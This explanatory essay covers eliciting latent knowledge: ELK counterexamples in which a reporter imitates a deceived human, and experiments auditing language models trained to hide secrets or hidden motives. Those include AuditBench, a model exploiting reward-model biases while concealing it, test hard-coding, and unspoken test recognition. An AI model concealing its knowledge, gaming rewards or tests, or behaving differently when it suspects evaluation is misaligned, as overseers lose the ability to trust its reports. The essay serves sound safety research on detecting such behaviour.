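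But the model of a person stays the same size, while the definition may grow with the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the human simulator takes a billion bits to write down and the definition takes a thousandth as many bits as the predictor. The direct translator would be shorter until the predictor reached a trillion bits, and longer after that. A penalty on complexity would then work in every early test and fail later. The report acknowledges that this growth can't go on forever, because the complexity of the physical world is limited.

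Another idea is to penalise computation. A human simulator has to reason through a person's view of the whole scene, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This also fails if the predictor is so large that even looking up the answer means consulting a large share of, say, 10 trillion variables. But the direct translator still has the advantage of reusing the predictor's reasoning, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make honesty the policy that needs the least computation.

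Builders can also penalise reporters for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor presumably works out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer early. The breaker replies with a careful thief who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, so a reporter that stops as soon as it can tell what they will believe says the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether the thief takes it.

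### What the contest found

In early 2022, others submitted proposals for prize money to the Alignment Research Center, which had published Christiano's report. The center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample already listed. The organisers then described a further counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

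Sam Marks proposed to penalise sudden changes of answer. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a picture of the diamond in front of the camera faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the picture goes up between two frames of the video. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator answers "no" throughout, because the diamond is gone each time, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" once the picture goes up too fast to see.

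To use this, a trainer needs to know which scenes are close together. The natural measure is how similar the predictor's internal states are, but this may be useless, depending on how the predictor stores the world. If it kept a list of sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would barely alter the list but would describe a very different world. An invertible scrambling g can also move neighbouring states far apart without changing any forecast.

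Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because a direct translator's answers should be full of useful information. But a reporter could also pass information in code through its answers to questions that people can't check. If asked what was happening on the far side of the Moon, it could give whichever answer fitted the code.

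In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the contest, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data would not be enough and that training would probably have to depend on a model's structure as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a result of this kind. They call an agent honest if it reports its own beliefs, and they show that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

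The objective rewards answers that the evaluator marks as true. An agent that predicts the evaluator's marks therefore scores as well as possible everywhere, including where the evaluator is wrong. A strategy that accepts any robustly capable agent gives no basis for rejecting this one.

The theorem shows only that no such strategy is certain to produce an honest agent. It leaves open how often one would, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine the agent's internal workings. It does mean that collecting more labels of the same kind can't alone guarantee an honest agent.

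### Must people understand everything?

A perfect direct translator would still leave things out, because the translation keeps only what has a place in the human ontology. Suppose an AI's plan involves machines so small and strange that people have no concept of them. The direct translator might report, accurately in human terms, that people are in control, even though the machines could overpower them at any time.

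Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem, but tentatively concluded that it probably isn't. In his view, events that people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people can understand. If the machines are going to overpower everyone next month, people can ask whether they will be free and unharmed next month, and they can understand the answer without having a concept of the machines.

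Slow manipulation is harder to deal with, because no single step looks wrong. The report describes an advertiser who picks a ten-second advertisement so skilfully that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips and can find no fault in how they reached that decision. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing possible futures. Suppose 1,000 advertisements look equally harmless, and the AI predicts that the viewer will care about paperclips after one of them but not after the other 999. The viewer can then distrust that one advertisement without knowing how it works.

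They also explain how this comparison could go wrong. Breathing air of a slightly different composition might slowly make people lose their reason. If most possible mixtures had that effect, ordinary air would be the exception, and the comparison would mark sanity as suspicious. They suggest favouring the conditions people are adapted to, which seems sensible but requires someone to know which conditions matter.

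Christiano's conclusion depends on several conditions:

- People's own AI is about as capable as any AI working against them.
- It can keep people safe and preserve their options while they learn more.
- People who have time and safety will reach conclusions that they would be right to trust.
- Whatever reasoning steers the long-term effects is open to questioning, even if computers built from the tiny machines carry it out.

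The last condition addresses the worry that the AI might look only a few weeks ahead while the harm takes decades. Christiano replies that if the AI is causing the harm on purpose, some process must be reasoning about the distant result, and people can question that process. This seems right for deliberate harm, but if no part of the system foresees an accident, the model contains no knowledge of it to translate. If the AI believes that the fishery will be fine, an honest reporter will say so, and only better science could correct that belief.

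His argument therefore implies that people need less translation, but still some. They do not need a concept of the tiny machines, but they do need true answers about their own freedom and safety, and a human simulator would answer as a deceived person would.

### A few plain facts

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that people need to translate only enough of the model to answer a small set of plain questions. They would ask whether the picture comes from the camera, whether the camera is pointing at the room or at a picture of the room, whether the people in the room are real, and whether anyone is forcing them to look content. If the reporter gives an unsatisfactory answer to any of these, people can reject the plan without learning how the deception works.

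These questions are all about why things look normal. A video of healthy people usually looks normal because healthy people are in front of a working camera. If a recording has replaced them, the video looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The report's goal is a reporter that can tell these two causes apart, even if it describes anything stranger as chance.

This can work even when people's concepts are poor. Suppose people believe flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, the reporter should report that miasma was present, since that is the people's word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should report no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same.

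Under this proposal, people judge only whether they will be safe and well tomorrow. They leave later decisions and harder questions, such as what a good future would be like, to their selves of the next day, who do the same in turn. Small errors could accumulate. If each daily handover had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such error in a century would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues accept that the process might go wrong, but point out that people without AI also depend on their future selves in this way.

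One response to the report raises the question of how the system would identify which plain facts matter. In a hypothetical case, a surgical robot finds a plan that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works and the dog looks healthy, but it can't live on any food on Earth, because its body needs mirror-image nutrients. The same change wouldn't harm a diamond. Someone who didn't know that molecules can have mirror-image forms would ask whether the dog was healthy and be told "yes", and the dog would then starve.

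Asking about consequences, such as whether the dog will be alive in a month, would have caught this. So the example supports asking about outcomes people care about instead of relying on a general word like "healthy". It also shows that a short list of facts is adequate only if it covers those outcomes, and that the reporter should be able to refuse a question when its words no longer fit.

Translating less also makes the translation easier to test, since a yes-or-no variable for "the camera is working" may take few choices to specify. The breaker's reply still applies, though, because even one plain fact could have a very long definition in a large enough predictor. If people got one reliable answer, they could help train other reporters by requiring their answers to agree with it.

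### Labels that a false dictionary can satisfy

A critic who approaches the problem through logic argues that it is one of two other problems, depending on what people want. If they want the reporter's answers to be true, someone has to check the AI's beliefs against the world, which amounts to automating science. If they only want to know what the AI believes, someone has to work out what its internal variables stand for, which amounts to automating interpretability, the option the critic recommends.

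The distinction is good, and it matches the earlier one between a correct translation and a correct model, but it doesn't make the problem easier. Christiano and colleagues regard their approach as closely related to interpretability, and they expect both to struggle with the same cases. When a human concept is a very complicated function of a network's activations, researchers can easily invent the structure they hoped to find. They need a rule for choosing between interpretations, and if they had one that always worked, they could use it to train a reporter.

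The same critic points out that a reporter can be honest, in the sense that it always reads something the AI believes, and still mistranslate it. Suppose the reporter reads the predictor's variable for "the pedestal is carrying the usual weight" and translates it as "the diamond is there". The two go together in every training scene. If a thief then swaps the diamond for glass of equal weight, the reporter still answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there. It has mistranslated the variable, though it read the weight correctly and didn't imitate a person.

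Some false dictionaries are accidents that more labels would remove. Suppose a predictor has a million yes-or-no variables, and each matches any given label by chance half the time. After ten labelled scenes, about 1,000 variables (1,000,000 ÷ 2^10) will have matched every label by luck. After 40 scenes, the chance that any variable has done so is only about one in a million. The variable for weight would still match all 40 labels, because its agreement with them isn't luck. To rule it out, someone has to think of the glass diamond and include it in a labelled scene.

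The critic proposes studying how a variable got its meaning. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others learned the name from them. Similarly, researchers could record when a variable first appears in training and which data produced it, then follow it as the network grows. A variable that appeared when the network first saw scales would be a poor candidate for "diamond". This could help where researchers control the training and concepts arise one at a time, but it would be harder if the network reorganised all its concepts at once.

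### Possible or likely?

The report's argument is about what could happen. The contest announcement says that the situations in the counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". In the hardest of them, the right translation is enormously complex, a person's reasoning takes little computation to imitate, and the tampering leaves no trace that anyone could find. The report doesn't estimate how often real systems will meet these conditions. Researchers' findings from inside GraphCast and AlphaZero are some evidence that the mismatch is not always extreme.

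Christiano and colleagues chose the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also find it quicker to test ideas on paper against simple imaginary cases than to run experiments on messy real ones. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case has a solution.

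In a later discussion of the Alignment Research Center's report, one reviewer objected that researchers should rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster, rather than discard any that could fail. This is surely right for someone deciding which proposals to use. A penalty on computation that made an honest reporter more likely would be worth having even if a breaker could describe a world where it fails. Christiano and colleagues recommend combining several of the proposals they showed could fail when building a system in practice.

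They also describe two reasons people are optimistic. Some expect a reporter trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly too, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and direct translation may be the most natural way to use that. Others expect people to manage with weaker AI systems they can supervise, and to use those systems to solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. The counterexamples and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues don't rule out either possibility.

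The vault's owner therefore can't treat a reporter's perfect score in training as proof that it is honest. How worried the owner should be depends on how often training produces a human simulator. Researchers can estimate that frequency only by training reporters on questions whose answers the researchers know but the reporters' evaluators do not.

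## Experiments on recovering what a model knows but does not show

Researchers can build a small version of the vault from a language model. They give the model a fact, train or prompt it so that its answers misstate or omit the fact, and then try to recover the fact from its activations. Because they know the fact, they can measure how often they succeed. That measurement is informative only when compared with how often someone can recover the fact just by questioning the model.

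### Early searches for truth inside a model

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth in a model's activations without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one for each possible answer, and searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂. The search minimised

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, as they should. The second prevents the method from meeting that condition by giving each a probability of one half. On ten sets of questions with known answers, the method was right about 4 percentage points more often than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led the models to answer wrongly.

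Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can satisfy this formula perfectly while tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not just truth. When they added an irrelevant word to the examples, or the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often found the word or opinion instead. Finding Alice's opinion is more worrying, because a probe that reports what somebody believes is a human simulator.

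Labels help recover what a model knows. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models' outputs were much worse at separating true statements from false ones when the name was present, and the best linear probe closed 89% of that gap. It closed 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets closer to the vault example, in which several measurements may all indicate success because they have been tampered with. Their detectors beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

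### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word does not appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints in them. Both clever prompting and methods that read the model's activations recovered the word.

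The group then tried three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025):

- **A word.** These models learned Taboo from 300 conversations.
- **A coded instruction.** The prompt contains an ordinary request and a second instruction in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model obeys the second instruction, for example by replying in Polish, and never reveals it.
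- **The user's gender.** The model learned from 500 answers to personal questions, all suited to a user of one gender. It gives advice to match, but denies knowing the gender.

Separate tasks confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, when asked to give hints for any word of its choice, a Taboo model consistently chose the secret one. A smaller model then acted as auditor and guessed the secret from one exchange, with or without the output of another method.

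The most successful method was prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. It recovered the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time without using the activations. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked about as well. Reading the activations also helped the auditor with these two secrets, though less. Almost no method worked on Taboo.

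Cywiński and colleagues suggest that reading the activations often failed because a model can refuse to reveal a word without retrieving it. The word is then stored in the network's weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training, but may be missing from the activations that the auditor reads.

A planted secret can be unrealistically easy to read. An earlier draft of the same work reported much better results from reading the Taboo models' activations, but those models had trained on almost nothing except the game, which left traces of the secret throughout their activations. The success largely disappeared once the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

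### Models that answer questions about activations

Instead of looking for one variable at a time, researchers can train a second language model to read activations and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They put a question to the copy with placeholder symbols in front of it, and at each placeholder they add an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h:

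h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as h. The copy then trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some contain questions about instructions that the original model had received, some contain yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the copy to give the words just before or after the activations. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret.

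On Taboo, the resulting oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. On the coded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best questioning method on two of the three secrets, but it scored well below prefilling on the coded instruction.

Another of their tests involved no secrecy. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. For the three openly available models, the oracle correctly stated facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training. Since the fine-tuned models would answer such questions, asking them directly worked much better, with over 80% of answers correct.

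The oracles also give answers they have no basis for, because nobody trained them to express doubt. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle given the activations from just before a model chose between answers A and B could barely predict the choice. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. It also made up numbers when asked for the answers to arithmetic problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check.

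### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement by using two models. The first turns an activation h into a paragraph of text, and the second turns the paragraph back into an activation ĥ. Training makes |h − ĥ|² small, so a description scores well if the second model can rebuild the activation from it. Both models start as copies of the model under study and train first on summaries written by another model, so that the descriptions start out in readable English. After training, the pair reproduces 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

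Paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two models. But the descriptions often contain made-up details of the text that the model was reading, and this did not improve with training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more reliable than claims that appear only once.

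Interventions give better evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for odd numbers, but Claude gave even ones after seeing a line of code that rewarded them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations made Claude give odd numbers more often. The edit did not add an instruction to produce odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something that Claude's choice depended on.

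These descriptions may also help with the recognition rate r, which testers could not estimate from behaviour alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, though it never wrote this down, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations was under 1%. Because there is no independent record of what Claude recognised, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure fell, or at least did not rise, when they made the tests more realistic, and that it rose or fell as expected when they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from recognising a test. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but they don't make 16% an estimate of r. On a test involving blackmail, the method flagged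 fewer runs than Claude's own written remarks did.

To test a case where the right answer was known, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. It was trained on documents about a made-up Oxford paper listing 52 biases of the reward models that score AI outputs in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it found out that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in scoring. Auditors with the descriptions succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing any training data, and auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

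The improvement is real, but an auditor that fails six times in seven is not a reliable safeguard. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the fake paper almost immediately, and the descriptions then added nothing.

### Does reading the internals beat asking?

The broadest comparison so far favours questioning the model, provided that the questioner is inventive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly preferring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded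 if any one was correct.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied prefilled replies | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the auditor had to write them itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. No tool that used the models' internals did as well as the three in the table. Among models with the milder training against confessing, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but made little difference on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the tougher training, they lowered the success rate by three or four points.

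Some of the failures came from the auditor. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, and a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming-contest problems. Despite this good clue, the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Asking the model has a weakness too, since it may work least well in the cases that worry people most. Prefilling and similar tricks work by taking the model out of its usual role, in which training has taught it not to reveal what it knows. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors without access to internals did much better on models that mentioned their planted bias in their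 written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

The tools' results look worse when researchers haven't planted anything for them to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from models' responses to real users' prompts, then found causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the two inputs were renamed a and b. The researchers then gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions.

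The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Only 0.6% of the edits that mattered came with a description stating that one caused the other. A planted secret is easier to detect because it stands out, like the idea of gold in a conversation that never mentions gold. Here, the cause was visible in the prompt along with everything else. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a decision. Their result suggests that the tools may do poorly on such questions, though it doesn't test them directly.

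Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where reading a model's internals worked better than reading the text, without a planted secret. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essay writer's native language. The collections of texts supplied the correct answers. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. It seems to pick up these facts to predict the next word, but can't report them when asked.

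A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so someone who wanted to know a writer's native language would do better to ask Opus than to examine Qwen's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) makes a similar point about earlier tests, some of which a describing model could pass using only the input text. But asking a stronger model requires having one that people trust, and no stronger model is available when the model being studied is already the strongest.

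### Testing translation from unfamiliar variables

In all these experiments, the hidden fact was a human concept and the model had learned from human writing. A secret word or a user's gender has a name, and the researchers knew what kind of thing to look for. The newest method depends on the concept having a name, because it replaces the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. If a variable has no English description, the text has to approximate it or leave it out. The variable might then be part of the 20–40% of variation that the descriptions fail to reproduce, but that portion also contains a lot of noise. A better reconstruction score wouldn't show whether the descriptions had captured the variable, either. Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training the score kept improving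 while the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period.

A simulated physical system would allow a direct test, because researchers can choose the unfamiliar variables themselves and still know every hidden fact. For example, they could simulate a star with a visible planet and a dark companion ten times as massive as Jupiter, all moving in one plane. A simulated telescope would record only the planet, and the translators would have to determine whether the companion is currently inside the planet's orbit.

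Relative to the star, the positions and velocities of the two bodies make eight numbers. Call the four positions a and the four velocities b. One round of scrambling replaces b with b + h(a), then replaces a with a + k(b), using the new b. The functions h and k can be as complicated as anyone likes, since subtracting them in reverse order undoes the round exactly. Several rounds make up an invertible map g of the kind that no forecast can detect. The experiment would then go as follows:

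1. One team chooses g and trains a network to forecast the planet's path through a middle layer of eight numbers, which must equal g of the true state.
2. The team uses g⁻¹ to check that the middle layer really does contain the companion's position. It discards any case where it doesn't.
3. A second team, which doesn't know g, receives the eight numbers for each case and the telescope's record. It may run the rule that advances the numbers but not look inside, because the rule might unscramble them on the way.
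4. The second team also gets 300 labelled cases, all with a companion that a person could locate from the planet's path.
5. It is scored on cases where a person looking at the path would get the answer wrong.

The last two steps distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, as the hatch and the recording did in the vault. The second step rules out missing information in the network as the cause of a failure.

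For comparison, another network should learn from only the same 300 labels and the telescope's record, which is the nearest equivalent to plain questioning. If it does as well as the translators, reading the internals has added nothing. The translators should also receive a network trained on systems with no companion, without being told that there is none, to see whether they report one anyway.

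The number of scrambling rounds determines how hard the task is. With no scrambling, the companion's position can be read directly. If each round takes 200 yes-or-no choices to specify, ten rounds take 2,000, and the earlier bound for a 1% error rate is about 140,000 labelled cases. If translators succeeded with 300, they must have used something besides the labels, perhaps by looking for variables that change smoothly or obey a short law. Chen and colleagues' double pendulum experiment was similar, but the network that translated its four variables learned from the true angles and speeds, in ordinary cases like the ones it was tested on.

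Translators who know Newton's law would have an unfair advantage, because they could search for variables that obey it. A harder version would replace gravity with an invented force that only the first team knows.

Even then, g has an exact inverse because somebody built it that way, whereas a network that learns its own representation of the world might have nothing in it that corresponds exactly to a companion. Researchers could get closer to that case by penalising a network during training whenever a probe can read a familiar quantity from any layer, so that it develops other quantities instead. The simulator would still supply the truth about the companion. But nobody would have g⁻¹, so if the translators failed, it would be unclear whether they had missed the companion or the network had never represented it.
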